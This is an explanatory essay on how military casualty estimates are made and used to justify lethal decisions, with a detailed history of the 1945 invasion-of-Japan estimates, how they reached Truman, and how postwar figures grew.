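# Casualty forecasts as justification for lethal decisions, and the standards AI advisers should meet

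## Forecasts, planning figures, limits and tallies

A casualty estimate is the number of people a military operation is expected to kill, wound or leave missing. Armed forces need these estimates to decide how many hospital beds to ship and how many replacements to train. Commanders and political leaders also use them to justify decisions. A government may defend a bombing by citing how many soldiers it would have lost in an invasion, and an officer may approve an air strike because the expected civilian deaths fall below a set number. Software, including artificial intelligence (AI) systems, now produces some of these estimates.

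The practice raises the questions of how estimates of death come to legitimise killing and what standards an AI system should meet if it supplies the estimates. "Casualties", "estimate" and "legitimise" each have more than one meaning, so answering either question requires some care with words.

### One number, four uses

Suppose an army plans to send 5,000 soldiers across a river to take a port and expects ten days of fighting. Four people each write a paper about the operation, for different purposes, and all four papers contain the figure "500 casualties".

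| Kind of number | Purpose | What "500" means for the river crossing | If 300 soldiers become casualties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | To predict | The operations staff expects about 500 casualties | The forecast was 200 too high |
| Planning figure | To provision | The chief surgeon has beds, blood and transport for 500 | The supplies sufficed, and the spare beds are no error |
| Limit | To permit | The general must ask the defence minister before attacking if the staff expects more than 500 | Nothing follows, since the limit was never a statement about what would happen |
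| Tally | To record | A clerk has counted 500 after the battle | The clerk has miscounted |

Forecasts of this kind are based on tallies from past wars, so an army that keeps poor tallies will forecast badly. US planners work with the number of wounded per 1,000 soldiers per day. A rate of eight, applied to 5,000 soldiers for ten days, gives 400 wounded, not counting the killed and missing. To improve such rates, D'Souza, Zouris and colleagues, in *Forecasting Wounded-In-Action Casualty Rates for Ground Combat Operations*, collected data on 291 operations, from the Second World War to Afghanistan, including the size of the force, the length of the fighting, the terrain, the climate and the strength of the enemy. They fitted several statistical models to 70 per cent of the operations and tested them on the other 30 per cent. The model they chose did better than the official tool of the time,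 which took its starting rates from only seven data points.

In the same data, most operations had low casualty rates and a few had rates far above the rest. A single number, such as the average, hides that pattern. If the river crossing has an 80 per cent chance of causing 300 casualties and a 20 per cent chance of causing 1,300, the average is 500, which matches neither outcome. If the staff had recorded both outcomes and their probabilities, a count of 300 would not have looked like an error.

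Those percentages are probabilities, which express how likely an event is on a scale from 0 (impossible) to 1 (certain), or from 0 to 100 per cent. If a staff gives a 20 per cent chance to each of a hundred events, about twenty of them should happen. This match between stated chances and results is called calibration. A range consists of two numbers and the chance that the truth lies between them, for example "300 to 900 casualties, with a probability of 80 per cent". Without the percentage, the reader cannot tell whether a result of 1,000 should be surprising.

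The average is the wrong number for a surgeon to plan for, because a hospital with 500 beds has enough in four cases out of five but is 800 short in the fifth. In 2000 Zouris and Blood warned in *Medical Resource Planning for Combat Operations* that planners who supplied the average patient load could run short in the peak periods of an operation, and they proposed using percentiles instead. The 95th percentile would be enough in 95 cases out of 100, so a planner who adopts it deliberately chooses a figure that will usually be too high.

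Civil emergency planning follows the same logic. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) describes a pandemic from an unknown pathogen in which half the population falls ill, and gives it a chance of 5 to 25 per cent over five years. The government prepares for this pandemic even though it thinks it probably won't happen in that time. The UK Health Security Agency's *Health Security Risk Assessment (HSRA)* (2026), which builds its scenarios in a similar way, states that they are "not a prediction of what is most likely to happen". It also grades confidence in each likelihood separately from the likelihood itself. Confidence can be high even when the outcome is uncertain, as with the 50 per cent chance that a fair coin lands heads.

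Yet a forecast and a planning figure differ in how they are used, and one can easily become the other. Navy Medicine's toolkit for US military planners estimates casualties, then the flow of patients, then the hospital care they will need, so a forecast can become a planning figure within a single program. Mistaking a planning figure for a forecast does more harm. Someone might find the surgeon's generous 500 in a file and quote it, without the explanation, as the number the army expected to lose. The U.S. Army (1960) put a caution of sorts at the front of a field manual for medical planners, offering its casualty rates and experience factors as a guide, but a person who comes across one of those rates in a speech will not see that caution.

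A limit expresses how much harm an authority will let a subordinate risk without asking, so no battle can prove it wrong. In the military, the casualty cut-off value is the number of expected civilian deaths above which a strike needs approval from a higher authority. Applying a limit requires a forecast, which gives people an interest in what the forecast turns out to be. If the limit is 500, a general who wants to avoid asking the minister for approval has a reason to welcome an estimate of 490 and send back one of 510.

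### Casualties and deaths

Casualties are the killed, wounded and missing combined. In everyday speech, people often use the word to mean only deaths, which can inflate a death toll several times over. If the 500 casualties of the river crossing are 90 killed, 400 wounded and 10 missing, a newspaper that prints "500 dead" has reported more than five times the number killed.

Official usage of "casualty" is broader still. The US Department of Defense's *Casualty Status* lists eight statuses that personnel offices may record for a casualty. One is "deceased", and others cover the missing and several grades of illness or injury. The US Military Health System's *Wounded in Action* (2022) counts burns, fractures and concussion from a blast as well as wounds that pierce the body, and includes some people who are "not seriously" hurt. Tallies can report these groups separately. The Congressional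 Research Service's *American War and Military Operations Casualties* (2016), a compilation for the US Congress that goes back to 1775, gives figures for the wounded as well as causes of death.

The distinction matters most when a leader compares one side's losses with the other's. Suppose the minister claims that bombing the port spared the army 500 casualties and killed 200 civilians. On the proportions above, the bombing prevented 90 soldiers' deaths and killed 200 civilians. There may still be an argument for it, since the 400 wounded count for something and so may a government's duty to its own troops, but the minister has to make that argument and can't just subtract 200 from 500 and claim a gain of 300.

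### Three senses of "legitimise"

To legitimise a killing can mean to give it legal authority, to justify it morally, or to win acceptance for it from colleagues or the public. The term is similarly ambiguous in political theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) distinguishes a descriptive sense of a government's legitimacy from a normative one. In the descriptive sense, which comes from the sociologist Max Weber, a regime is legitimate if its people believe it is. In the normative sense, its power must meet some standard of justification, and people's belief in its legitimacy is not enough.

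Beetham (1991), in *The Legitimation of Power*, thought Weber's definition was a disaster for social science because it seemed to make legitimacy depend on who ran the best publicity. Beetham proposed three conditions instead: power must follow established rules, beliefs shared by rulers and ruled must justify those rules, and the ruled must show their consent through a public act, such as voting or swearing allegiance. Beetham was writing about lasting relations of power rather than single decisions, and refused to count the public relations of the powerful as legitimation. That refusal is too strict for lethal decisions. Leaders use casualty figures to win acceptance, often successfully, and an account with no word for this would leave out much of what the figures are used for.

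In the river crossing, the attack can be justified in one of the three senses without being justified in the others. If the staff expects 450 casualties, the general has legal authority to attack without asking the minister. The attack remains within the rule even if there are 900 casualties, because the rule concerns expected casualties. The moral question is whether the port was worth 450 casualties, and legal authority does not settle it. The public may accept the attack because of an invented figure, or reject it despite an honest one.

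### The reason that moved a decision and the reason offered later

A casualty figure may have influenced the people who made a decision, or somebody may have produced it afterwards to defend what they did. Philosophers similarly distinguish between reasons that favour an act and the reasons for which a person acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) gives the example of a finance minister who introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The tax will reduce child obesity, which is a good reason to introduce it. A corrupt minister might introduce the same tax because it will profit her husband's low-sugar drinks company. The reduction in obesity still favours the tax, though it played no part in her decision.

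A late justification can therefore still be a good one. If the general tells a parliamentary inquiry that the assault spared the army a long siege, and no document from before the assault mentions a siege, the inquiry has grounds to doubt that the prospect of one influenced the decision. But it has learned very little about whether a siege would have been worse. Dated documents can show what the general had in mind, while judging how bad a siege would have been requires knowledge of the port and its garrison. Historians still argue over both questions in the case of the estimates for a 1945 invasion of Japan.

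An honest forecast can also be wrong. The encyclopedia entry discusses an example from the philosopher Judith Thomson, in which a person comes home and flips a light switch, which by a freak coincidence sets off a flash that badly burns a neighbour. Given all the facts, the person should have left the switch alone, but flipping it was permissible given what anyone could have known. Philosophers disagree about which verdict settles what the person ought to have done, but both are useful for casualty forecasts. Whether the attack was the better course depends on all the facts, while whether the general deserves blame depends more on what the staff knew and how carefully they looked. This is why it matters so much what an estimate was based on at the time.

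### Irreversible acts and the alternative that nobody observes

A government can try a sugar tax in one region first, and if it later doubts the tax, it can repeal it and watch what happens to obesity. A decision to kill can't be tested or reversed in this way. If new information arrives the day after the assault, the army can change its next decision, but it cannot restore the dead and try the siege instead.

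Because the act cannot be undone, the forecast used to justify it can also never be fully checked. A justification by numbers normally needs two forecasts, one for the course the leaders chose and one for the baseline, the alternative they compare it with. If the staff expects 500 casualties from an assault and 2,000 from a siege, the claimed saving is 1,500. After the assault a clerk counts 600 casualties, so the assault forecast was 100 too low. Nobody can count the casualties of a siege that never happened. Suppose the garrison had food for only a week and would have surrendered after the army had suffered 50 casualties. The assault then caused 550 more casualties than necessary, but the general can always claim that it saved 1,400.

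Investigators may learn from captured papers how much food the garrison had, and other sieges give some idea of how many casualties a siege causes. Such evidence can make the figure of 2,000 more or less believable, though it cannot supply the missing tally. An air force that makes hundreds of strikes can also compare its estimates with the results and find out whether they run low, even though it never learns what the alternative to each strike would have led to. An invasion, or the decision to avoid one, happens only once, so its forecast can't be checked this way.

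Had the general chosen the siege, the forecast for the assault would have gone untested, and any deaths during the siege would also have been irreversible. Irreversibility therefore doesn't prove that waiting is right, but it does matter to the order in which to do things. An army that waits on Monday can usually still attack on Tuesday, with better information, but it can't undo an attack. Anyone using a forecast to justify an attack therefore needs a reason to attack now, as well as evidence that attacking is better than never attacking.

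### Decision-support systems and language models

A decision-support system is software that gathers information, predicts outcomes or recommends actions while a person formally decides. Armed forces have had such systems for decades. The older ones follow fixed rules, so the same inputs always give the same answer. One example is a program that calculates how far an aircraft can fly from its fuel and speed. Many newer ones use AI, which finds statistical patterns in large amounts of data, and it can be hard to trace how they reach a result. Neither kind is an autonomous weapon, which selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once someone activates it.

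*AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) divides the systems by main function into those that describe, those that predict and those that prescribe, though many do more than one of these. For the river crossing, a descriptive system would map the enemy's positions from drone footage, a predictive one would put the likely casualties at 500, and a prescriptive one would recommend the northern bridge. That recommendation depends on comparing the forecast losses and gains for each route, but an officer who receives only the recommendation may never see those forecasts.

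The word "support" can mislead. Nadibaidze and colleagues use it because everyone else does, but they don't assume that the systems always help the people who use them. They worry that an officer under time pressure may approve whatever appears on the screen. The officer would then have made the decision in little more than the legal sense.

A language model is an AI system trained on large amounts of text to answer questions and draft analysis in ordinary language. It builds an answer piece by piece, each time choosing words that are likely to follow the text so far. It becomes a decision-support system when a staff officer uses it to prepare a decision. If the officer asks how many casualties to expect from the crossing, the model can reply in a clear sentence that the army should expect about 500. That number might come from a casualty model that the system ran. It might equally be the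 surgeon's planning figure or the minister's limit, picked up from a file, or a number that merely fits the sentence. The officer cannot tell which from the sentence alone.

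## How the 1945 invasion casualty estimates were made

In June and July 1945, American officers and scientists estimated how many American casualties an invasion of Japan would cause. Many of their papers survive and show how they arrived at their numbers, how much they trusted them, and which estimates reached President Harry Truman.

The US planned to invade Japan in two stages. Troops would land on 1 November 1945 in southern Kyushu, the southernmost of Japan's four main islands, and around 1 March 1946 on the Tokyo Plain, the country's political and industrial centre. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the US armed services, wanted Kyushu in order to tighten the blockade and bombing of Japan, destroy enemy forces and support further advances. They had ordered only the first landing, and they disagreed about whether the second would be necessary, according to the CIA's *The Final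 Months of the War With Japan*, by the former senior intelligence official Douglas MacEachin. General George Marshall, the head of the army, believed that only an invasion could ensure a surrender on Allied terms, while Admiral Ernest King, the head of the navy, thought that ships and bombers might be enough. Any estimate for the whole campaign therefore depended on a guess about when Japan would surrender.

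### The estimates of June and July

*Details of the Campaign Against Japan*, a paper by the Joint Chiefs' Joint War Plans Committee dated 15 June 1945 and intended for Truman, estimated American casualties for three possible courses of the campaign.

| Course of the campaign | Killed | Wounded | Missing | Total casualties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Southern Kyushu, then north-western Kyushu | 25,000 | 105,000 | 2,500 | 132,500 |
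| Southern Kyushu, then the Tokyo Plain | 40,000 | 150,000 | 3,500 | 193,500 |
| Southern Kyushu, north-western Kyushu, then the Tokyo Plain | 46,000 | 170,000 | 4,000 | 220,000 |

In each row, about one casualty in five is a death. Each row covers a different scenario, so the three are not low, middle and high estimates of the same thing. The first applies only if Japan surrenders after losing Kyushu, and the committee thought it would be "a pure gamble" to count on that. The officers gave no range or probability for any row and did not show how they calculated the figures.

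The officers explained that they called the table an "educated guess" because Japanese resistance had varied too much to predict, from the short and bloody battle of Tarawa to the unopposed landing at Lingayen. They could not tell whether Kyushu would be more like Okinawa, where the fighting was still going on, or like Leyte in the Philippines. They were more confident that the casualty rate is highest while troops are storming a beach, and that losses after that grow with the length of the campaign and the strength of the opposition. From this they concluded that the best way to keep casualties down was to make as few landings as possible, and only in places that would decide the war.

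The table has no separate figure for southern Kyushu, but it can be calculated from the other totals. The third row adds only the Tokyo Plain to the first row, and its total is 87,500 casualties higher. Subtracting these from the second row leaves 106,000 for southern Kyushu, including 19,000 killed. The CIA study that sets out this calculation warns against relying on it too heavily, because the committee had estimated whole campaigns, and a landing might cause more or fewer casualties depending on what came before it.

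The staff of General Douglas MacArthur, who was to command the Kyushu landing, produced a very similar number. Marshall had cabled to ask what estimate MacArthur was using for planning. The reply, which reached Washington on 17 June, gave 50,800 battle casualties in the first 30 days and 105,050 in the first 90, plus 12,600 non-battle casualties. The staff of Admiral Chester Nimitz, who commanded the Pacific Fleet, expected 49,000 casualties in the first 30 days.

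This agreement does not confirm the estimates, because the committee and MacArthur's staff both made them when American intelligence expected the Japanese to have about 350,000 troops on Kyushu by November. If that number was wrong, both estimates would be wrong in the same direction.

Far higher figures came from outside the planning staffs. According to the History News Network's *Was Dwindling US Army Manpower a Factor in the Atom Bombing*, Secretary of War Henry Stimson distrusted the army's assurances about manpower and wanted civilians to examine them. His special assistant, Edward Bowles, brought in William Shockley, a physicist then directing research on anti-submarine warfare. Shockley's letter to Bowles of 21 July was titled "Proposal for Increasing the Scope of Casualties Studies", according to Ptak, a bookseller who has reproduced its central passage.

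As the title suggests, Shockley was proposing a study, which would examine whether troops' behavior in single battles predicts their nation's behavior in the war as a whole. Japanese garrisons had usually fought until nearly all their men were dead. If history showed that nations in Japan's position always behaved as their troops did, Shockley reasoned, Japan would have more dead and disabled by the time of its defeat than Germany had. In that case, the Americans would probably have to kill at least 5 to 10 million Japanese, and might suffer 1.7 to 4 million casualties, including 400,000 to 800,000 killed.

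The whole forecast depends on the "if", and the study meant to test it never took place. The war ended within weeks, and the letter stayed in Bowles's papers for five decades. It is good evidence that a well-informed scientist took such numbers seriously in July 1945, but much weaker evidence of how many casualties an invasion would have caused. It also gives no reason to think that Truman or the Joint Chiefs had seen the figures.

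Stimson also asked two economists from Harvard Business School to review how many replacements the army was training. They approved of the army's practice of preparing for "maximum requirements" instead of constantly revising an estimate of minimum needs. This practice produced planning figures, so a large number in the files on replacements may reflect only the army's caution.

### Turning past battles into a forecast

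All these estimates were based on earlier fighting, but they used several methods. One was to take the number of American casualties for each enemy soldier killed or captured and multiply it by the number of enemy soldiers still to be defeated. Planners did this after the battle of Saipan, a western Pacific island that US forces captured in 1944 after suffering 14,224 casualties. American POWs of Japan (2019), a history blog, gives the resulting "Saipan ratio" as four Americans lost for every seven Japanese. With 3.5 million soldiers defending Japan, that comes to 2 million American casualties.

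The planners of 1944 wrote of half a million American deaths, and many times that number of wounded, if US forces had to defeat all 3.5 million Japanese soldiers. That is one American death for every seven Japanese soldiers. It is consistent with the ratio of four Americans to seven Japanese if one of the four is killed and the other three are wounded or missing.

The ratio also depends heavily on which battle it comes from. The table below applies the ratios from three later battles to Kyushu, first with the 350,000 defenders that American intelligence expected and then with the 900,000 that Japanese documents showed after the war. It illustrates the method and is not an estimate anyone made in 1945.

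| Battle that supplies the ratio | US casualties to Japanese killed or captured | With 350,000 defenders | With 900,000 defenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luzon | 1 to 5 | 70,000 | 180,000 |
| Okinawa | 1 to 2 | 175,000 | 450,000 |
| Iwo Jima | 1 to 1.25 | 280,000 | 720,000 |

The highest result is more than ten times the lowest, although every cell uses the same formula and data from a real battle. The choice of battle alone makes a fourfold difference. Iwo Jima is tiny, and the Americans had little choice but to attack prepared positions there head-on. On Luzon, the largest island of the Philippines, they had room to go around them. Kyushu is large but mountainous, so a planner could justify either comparison.

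The calculation assumes that the Americans would kill or capture the entire garrison, but they planned to stop at a line about a third of the way up the island (Giangreco 1995, *Operation Downfall*). Many defenders in the north might never have fought, or Japan might have surrendered while they were still alive. In either case, the totals in the table are too high. The calculation also assumes that the ratio stays the same however large the garrison is. Doubling the number of defenders can more than double the attacker's losses if it deprives the attacker of local superiority, and then the totals in the right-hand column are too low.

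A second method applies the attackers' casualty rate from one battle to the next. If 2,000 of the 10,000 men who land become casualties, the planner expects 20 per cent casualties in the next landing. This method does not require an explicit estimate of the enemy's numbers, but it assumes that the enemy will be about as strong, relative to the attackers, as last time. The planner must also count the same kinds of troops in both battles, since infantrymen run a far greater risk than the clerks and mechanics who come ashore behind them.

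Casualty rates per thousand men per day take the length of a battle into account. In April 1945 a paper for the Joint Chiefs compared seven Pacific campaigns with the fighting in Italy and western Europe. In the Pacific, ground troops in combat suffered 7.45 casualties per 1,000 men per day, including 1.78 killed. The European rate was 2.16, including 0.36 killed. If 100,000 men fight for 30 days, the Pacific rate gives about 22,000 casualties and the European rate about 6,500. A planner who uses this method must estimate how long the battle will last, and forecasts often fail because that estimate is wrong. Giangreco gives the example of Leyte, which MacArthur expected to take with four divisions and to use as a base for eight air groups within 45 days. After 60 days, nine divisions were on the island and only a fraction of the aircraft were operating.

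Giangreco adds that actual casualties in the Pacific routinely exceeded the estimates, except in some operations around New Guinea, and that the gap was growing. He was writing to refute a historian who expected low losses on Kyushu, and he does not list the estimates beside the results, so the claim needs more support than he gives it. If he is right, anyone who handled these estimates in 1945 had good reason to raise them.

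Truman's advisers chose the simplest method of forecasting casualties, which is to say that a new operation will cause about as many as a particular earlier one did. The comparison requires no arithmetic and is easy to understand. But it assumes that the size of the force, the length of the battle and the strength of the enemy will all match those of the earlier operation, without anyone having to say whether they do.

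### What Truman asked for and what he heard

On 14 June Admiral William Leahy, Truman's chief of staff, told the Joint Chiefs that the president wanted estimates, at a meeting four days later, of how long an invasion would take and of the losses "in killed and wounded". He wanted the same estimates for an attempt to defeat Japan by blockade and bombing alone. Truman intended to choose the campaign that would lose the fewest American lives, and he considered time and money comparatively unimportant.

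Truman's request unsettled some of the planners. Admiral Donald Duncan, the navy's senior representative on the Joint Planning Staff, found it "a little disturbing" that the president was talking about making a decision after the Joint Chiefs had issued the order for Kyushu. General George Lincoln, his army counterpart, agreed that the commitment to Kyushu was already a fact. Over the next few days the planners debated what the estimate should be and whether to give Truman one at all.

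The Joint War Plans Committee supplied its casualty table for the invasion, but wrote that it could not estimate the time or losses of a blockade because it could not predict when Japan would concede. The draft then went to the Joint Planning Staff, which ranked between the committee and the Joint Chiefs. On 16 June that staff circulated a revised version. Most of the changes were minor, but the staff had removed the whole casualty table and the figure of 766,700 for the US troops who would take part in the Kyushu operation, without replacing either.

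The CIA study suggests that the planners feared how Truman would react. They may also have doubted the numbers, as the committee did, and the documents do not show how much each motive mattered. But doubt about forecasting is a poor explanation for removing the number of American troops, because the planners had to know that number to plan the operation.

Major General John Hull, the army's director of operations, knew that the losses on Okinawa had disturbed Truman, so he asked his staff for the casualties of recent Pacific battles and put them in a summary for Marshall to read aloud. Meanwhile, Marshall had sent MacArthur a second cable, in which he mentioned the president's concern about casualties and asked whether the 105,050 was a figure for planning medical needs or the number MacArthur expected. Many historians have read the cable as a hint that the number was too high. MacArthur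 replied that his staff had made a cautious estimate for logistics and that real losses would probably be far lower, but he did not say by how much.

MacArthur's explanation is plausible in principle, since medical planners have good reasons to estimate high. But the committee had reached almost the same total in a paper meant to tell the president what to expect, and Nimitz's staff had come within 2,000 of MacArthur's figure for the first month. If 105,050 was a generous planning figure, MacArthur should have been able to give the lower number he actually expected.

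Truman met his advisers at the White House on the afternoon of 18 June. Brigadier General McFarland (1945), in *Minutes of Meeting Held at the White House*, recorded that Marshall read out Hull's summary. According to the summary, experience in the Pacific had been so diverse that it would be "wrong to give any estimate in numbers". Marshall then went through the past battles:

| Battle | US killed, wounded and missing | Japanese killed and captured |
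|---|---|---|
| Leyte | 17,000 | 78,000 |
| Luzon | 31,000 | 156,000 |
| Iwo Jima | 20,000 | 25,000 |
| Okinawa, still incomplete | 41,700, including 7,700 in the navy | 81,000 |
| Normandy, first 30 days | 42,000 | not given |

He then cited MacArthur's operations since March 1944, in which 13,742 Americans and 310,165 Japanese had been killed, a ratio of 1 to 22. Much of the difference between this far more favorable ratio and the 1 to 5 for Luzon comes from counting wounded Americans only in the Luzon figure.

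Marshall declined to give a number, but he came close by reading a statement that there was reason to believe casualties in the first 30 days on Kyushu would not exceed those on Luzon. There had been 31,000 on Luzon. MacArthur's staff had forecast 50,800 for the same 30 days on Kyushu. Marshall had received that figure the day before but, as far as the minutes show, did not mention it. He also read the meeting a telegram in which MacArthur called the operation the most economical one possible in effort and lives but gave no casualty figure.

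Leahy was not satisfied and reminded the others that Truman wanted to know how many casualties to expect on Kyushu. He said that the troops on Okinawa had suffered 35 per cent casualties and that, since the fighting would be similar, applying the same percentage to the troops going to Kyushu would give a good estimate. He asked how many troops there would be. King objected that Okinawa had allowed only a frontal attack, whereas on Kyushu the Americans would land in three places and have room to manoeuvre. He expected casualties somewhere between those of Luzon and Okinawa. Marshall then gave the number of troops as 766,700, the total that the planners had removed from the paper two days earlier.

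Thirty-five per cent of 766,700 is about 268,000. McFarland did not record anyone stating that figure, and the conversation moved on to the strength of the Japanese. Minutes are a summary, and Truman or anyone else in the room could have worked it out on a notepad. Still, the president had asked for an estimate, and the recorded discussion did not finish the only calculation anyone proposed.

The result would have been a poor estimate in any case. The 34,000 ground casualties on Okinawa are 35 per cent of a force of about 97,000, which suggests that Leahy's percentage covered only the ground troops who did the fighting. The 766,700 was a much broader count. According to a footnote in the CIA study, later orders for the operation put about 350,000 troops in the landing divisions, and 35 per cent of that would be 122,500 casualties. King's comparison, taken literally, gives between 31,000 and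 41,700. Truman had thus heard two ways of estimating casualties for the same operation whose results differed by a factor of more than six, and there is no record of anyone telling him so.

Truman approved the Kyushu landing and put off deciding on the Tokyo Plain landing. He said he had hoped to prevent "an Okinawa from one end of Japan to the other".

### The garrison that kept growing

When Truman asked how much opposition to expect on Kyushu, Marshall said eight Japanese divisions, or about 350,000 troops. This was based on the Joint Intelligence Committee's work in mid-1944, which projected that Japan would have six combat divisions and two depot divisions, which trained and supplied replacements, there by the time of the invasion. Marshall also assured him that American ships and aircraft would have cut off reinforcements.

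The Americans could check this projection because they were reading Japanese military messages. Up to the White House meeting, the intercepts seemed to support it. Army intelligence estimated 246,000 troops on Kyushu in mid-May and 300,000 in mid-June. By 13 July the estimate had risen to 375,000, more than Marshall had forecast for November. On 21 July analysts reported three more divisions, and by 2 August they put the garrison at 534,000. Within days their estimate was close to 600,000. They also learned that two of the divisions they found after the meeting had been on Kyushu since early May. The garrison therefore already had the number of divisions that Marshall, at the meeting, projected for the autumn.

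Most of the new units were in the south, where the Americans intended to land. Analysts eventually identified nine combat divisions there, three times the number in the original projection. On 29 July Major General Charles Willoughby, MacArthur's intelligence chief, warned that if the buildup continued the Americans might attack "on a ratio of one to one, which is not the recipe for victory". On 4 August the Joint War Plans Committee recommended that the commanders in the Pacific prepare plans to land elsewhere.

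No record survives of anyone revising the casualty estimates to match the larger garrison that analysts were now reporting. The committee and MacArthur's staff had each estimated about 105,000 casualties for southern Kyushu, assuming a garrison little more than half that size. The planners had never written down how their totals depended on enemy strength, so nobody could simply recalculate them with the new number.

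Marshall asked MacArthur whether it would be better to invade a less heavily defended part of Japan. MacArthur replied that he did not believe the reports of "heavy strengths" in the south of the island. He wrote that intelligence had reported a large enemy build-up before every operation in his theatre, and that each report had been wrong. He saw no reason to change the plan.

MacArthur was wrong about the direction of past errors in estimates based on intercepts. A commander is entitled to discount a source that has repeatedly been wrong, but according to the CIA study, when these estimates had been inaccurate in his campaigns, they had usually been too low. They were too low again on Kyushu. The analysts had identified all 14 combat divisions on the island, but they put the garrison at 600,000, while Japanese documents showed 900,000 soldiers assigned to its defence at the time.

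## Whether the estimates guided the decision or defended it afterwards

The invasion never took place. The United States dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in early August 1945, the Soviet Union declared war on Japan between the two attacks, and Japan surrendered within days. American leaders later defended the bombings by citing the casualties an invasion would have caused. Their figures were much higher than those in the planners' June papers, and historians have debated for decades whether anyone in power believed such figures at the time.

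### How the number grew

Truman and Stimson each issued a statement on the day of the Hiroshima attack. According to the thesis *Casualty Estimates for the Invasion of Japan*, both wrote mostly about the new weapon and its development, and neither made much effort to justify its use. Stimson made the full case in *Harper's Magazine* in February 1947, writing that the invasion might have caused over a million American casualties. Truman gave a range in a 1953 letter. According to LobeLog's *America’s Hiroshima and Nagasaki 70 Years Later*, he claimed in his 1955 memoirs that an invasion would have killed half a million Americans and at least as many Japanese. By 1991 President George H. W. Bush was crediting Truman's decision with sparing "millions of American lives".

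| Year | Who gave the figure | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1945 | Joint War Plans Committee | 132,500 to 220,000 | American casualties |
| 1947 | Stimson | Over 1,000,000 | American casualties |
| 1953 | Truman | 250,000 to 1,000,000 | American casualties |
| 1955 | Truman | 500,000 | American deaths |
| 1991 | Bush | "Millions" | American lives |

Truman's 1955 figure of half a million is smaller than Stimson's million but implies greater losses, because it counts only deaths. At the committee's rate of about one death in five casualties, Stimson's million casualties would include some 200,000 deaths, while Truman's half a million deaths would imply about 2.4 million casualties. Truman's figure also exceeds the number of Americans who died in the whole of the Second World War, which was about 400,000.

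### The letter of January 1953

In December 1952 James Cate, a professor of medieval history at the University of Chicago and an editor of the official history of the wartime air force, wrote to Truman to ask when, and in what circumstances, he had decided to use the atomic bomb. The order to General Carl Spaatz to drop the first bomb as soon as the weather allowed after about 3 August was dated 25 July, a day before the Allies issued the Potsdam Declaration, their final demand for surrender. Yet Truman and Stimson had both given the impression that Truman decided only after Japan had rejected the declaration.

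In a handwritten draft reply, Truman recalled asking General Marshall, during the Potsdam conference in July 1945, how many casualties an invasion would cause. According to the draft, as quoted in the CIA study, Marshall answered that "one quarter of a million would be the minimum".

The draft then went to David Lloyd, a White House aide. His memo to Truman of 6 January 1953 is in a document collection that opens with the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Directive for Operation "Olympic"* (1945). Lloyd pointed out that in Stimson's book Marshall's estimate was over a million. He told Truman that "your recollection sounds more reasonable than Stimson's", but to avoid a conflict between the two, he changed the draft to say that Marshall expected at least a quarter of a million casualties and possibly "as much as a million". But Stimson had written only that he "was informed" of the million, without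 saying by whom.

Lloyd was careful about other details. He took the navy secretary, James Forrestal, off the list of people Truman had consulted, because Forrestal did not seem to have been at the Potsdam meetings until 28 July. He added an explanation of the date on Spaatz's order and checked it with a historian at the Department of Defense. He compared Truman's memory of the casualty figures with Stimson's and put both in the letter, though he found one harder to believe.

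In a letter published as *Truman's Reflections on the Atomic Bombings*, Truman (1953) wrote that he had asked Marshall about the toll "in lives" of a landing, but he gave Marshall's answer in casualties, which include the wounded. A reader who missed the difference would think Marshall had expected up to a million American deaths.

The letter is doubtful in other ways too. In it Truman described a meeting he called at Potsdam to discuss the bomb with Stimson, Marshall, Leahy, King, General Eisenhower, Secretary of State James Byrnes and others. MacEachin, who wrote the CIA study, checked the schedules of the people named and found that such a meeting could hardly have taken place unless it was very brief. None of the other participants Truman named ever described it. MacEachin suggests that Truman may have merged several conversations into one.

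Marshall may still have mentioned a quarter of a million in one of those conversations. That figure is close to the committee's 220,000, and by 24 July Marshall was telling the Allied military chiefs that Japan had about 500,000 troops on Kyushu and nearby islands. MacEachin considers it reasonable to think Marshall mentioned the figure but admits that this is conjecture. The quarter of a million could therefore be a real memory of 1945, but the million came from Lloyd's edits to the letter in 1953.

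### Five questions in one dispute

The argument over these figures combines five questions: whether high estimates existed in 1945, whether they reached Truman, whether he believed them, whether they influenced the decision to use the bomb, and whether they were accurate. High estimates could have existed even if the answer to every other question is no.

Rufus Miles, a retired civil servant, and Barton Bernstein, a historian at Stanford, began challenging the high casualty estimates in the mid-1980s. John Ray Skates, who had worked at the US Army's history centre, joined them in 1994 with a book on the invasion plans. D. M. Giangreco, an editor at an army journal, and Robert Newman defended Truman. Richard Frank used intercepted Japanese messages to reconsider the end of the war in *Downfall* (1999). J. Samuel Walker finds serious faults in both the traditional defence of the bombings and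 the revisionist attack on them. Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear weapons, has recently questioned whether Truman made the decision at all.

| Question | Yes | No, or only in part |
|---|---|---|
| Did high estimates exist in 1945? | Giangreco, Newman | Miles, Bernstein, Skates and Walker: the military planners did not support them |
| Did they reach Truman? | Giangreco | Bernstein and Walker: not from his military chiefs |
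| Did he believe them? | Giangreco | Bernstein: no document from 1945 shows it |
| Did they move the decision to use the bomb? | Giangreco, Newman | Walker: a far smaller number was enough; Wellerstein: Truman took no part in that decision |
| Were they accurate? | Giangreco: they were realistic | Miles, Bernstein and Skates: they were far too high; Frank: the lower June figures were out of date by August |

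### Hoover's memorandum and the army's comment

High estimates did exist. In History News Network's *Remember the Smithsonian's Atomic Bomb Exhibit?*, Newman relies on Shockley's estimate of 400,000 to 800,000 American dead and says projections from 1944 and 1945 ranged from about 35,000 casualties a month to two million in total. The army also planned to replace 720,000 "dead and evacuated wounded" during the campaign, as American Heritage's *Too Many Purple Hearts* reports, and monthly draft calls rose from 60,000 to 100,000. But the 720,000 is a planning figure, and Shockley's numbers came from a proposal for a study. The dispute is about who endorsed the high numbers and whether Truman saw them.

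The best evidence that Truman saw such an estimate is former president Herbert Hoover's "Memorandum on Ending the Japanese War", written after Truman asked him for advice in May 1945. It recommended offering Japan lenient terms and argued that avoiding an invasion would save 500,000 to 1,000,000 American lives. The Wilson Quarterly's *Hiroshima Revisited* puts the total casualties implied by that many deaths at two to five million. Hoover was arguing for a negotiated peace, so a high number helped his case.

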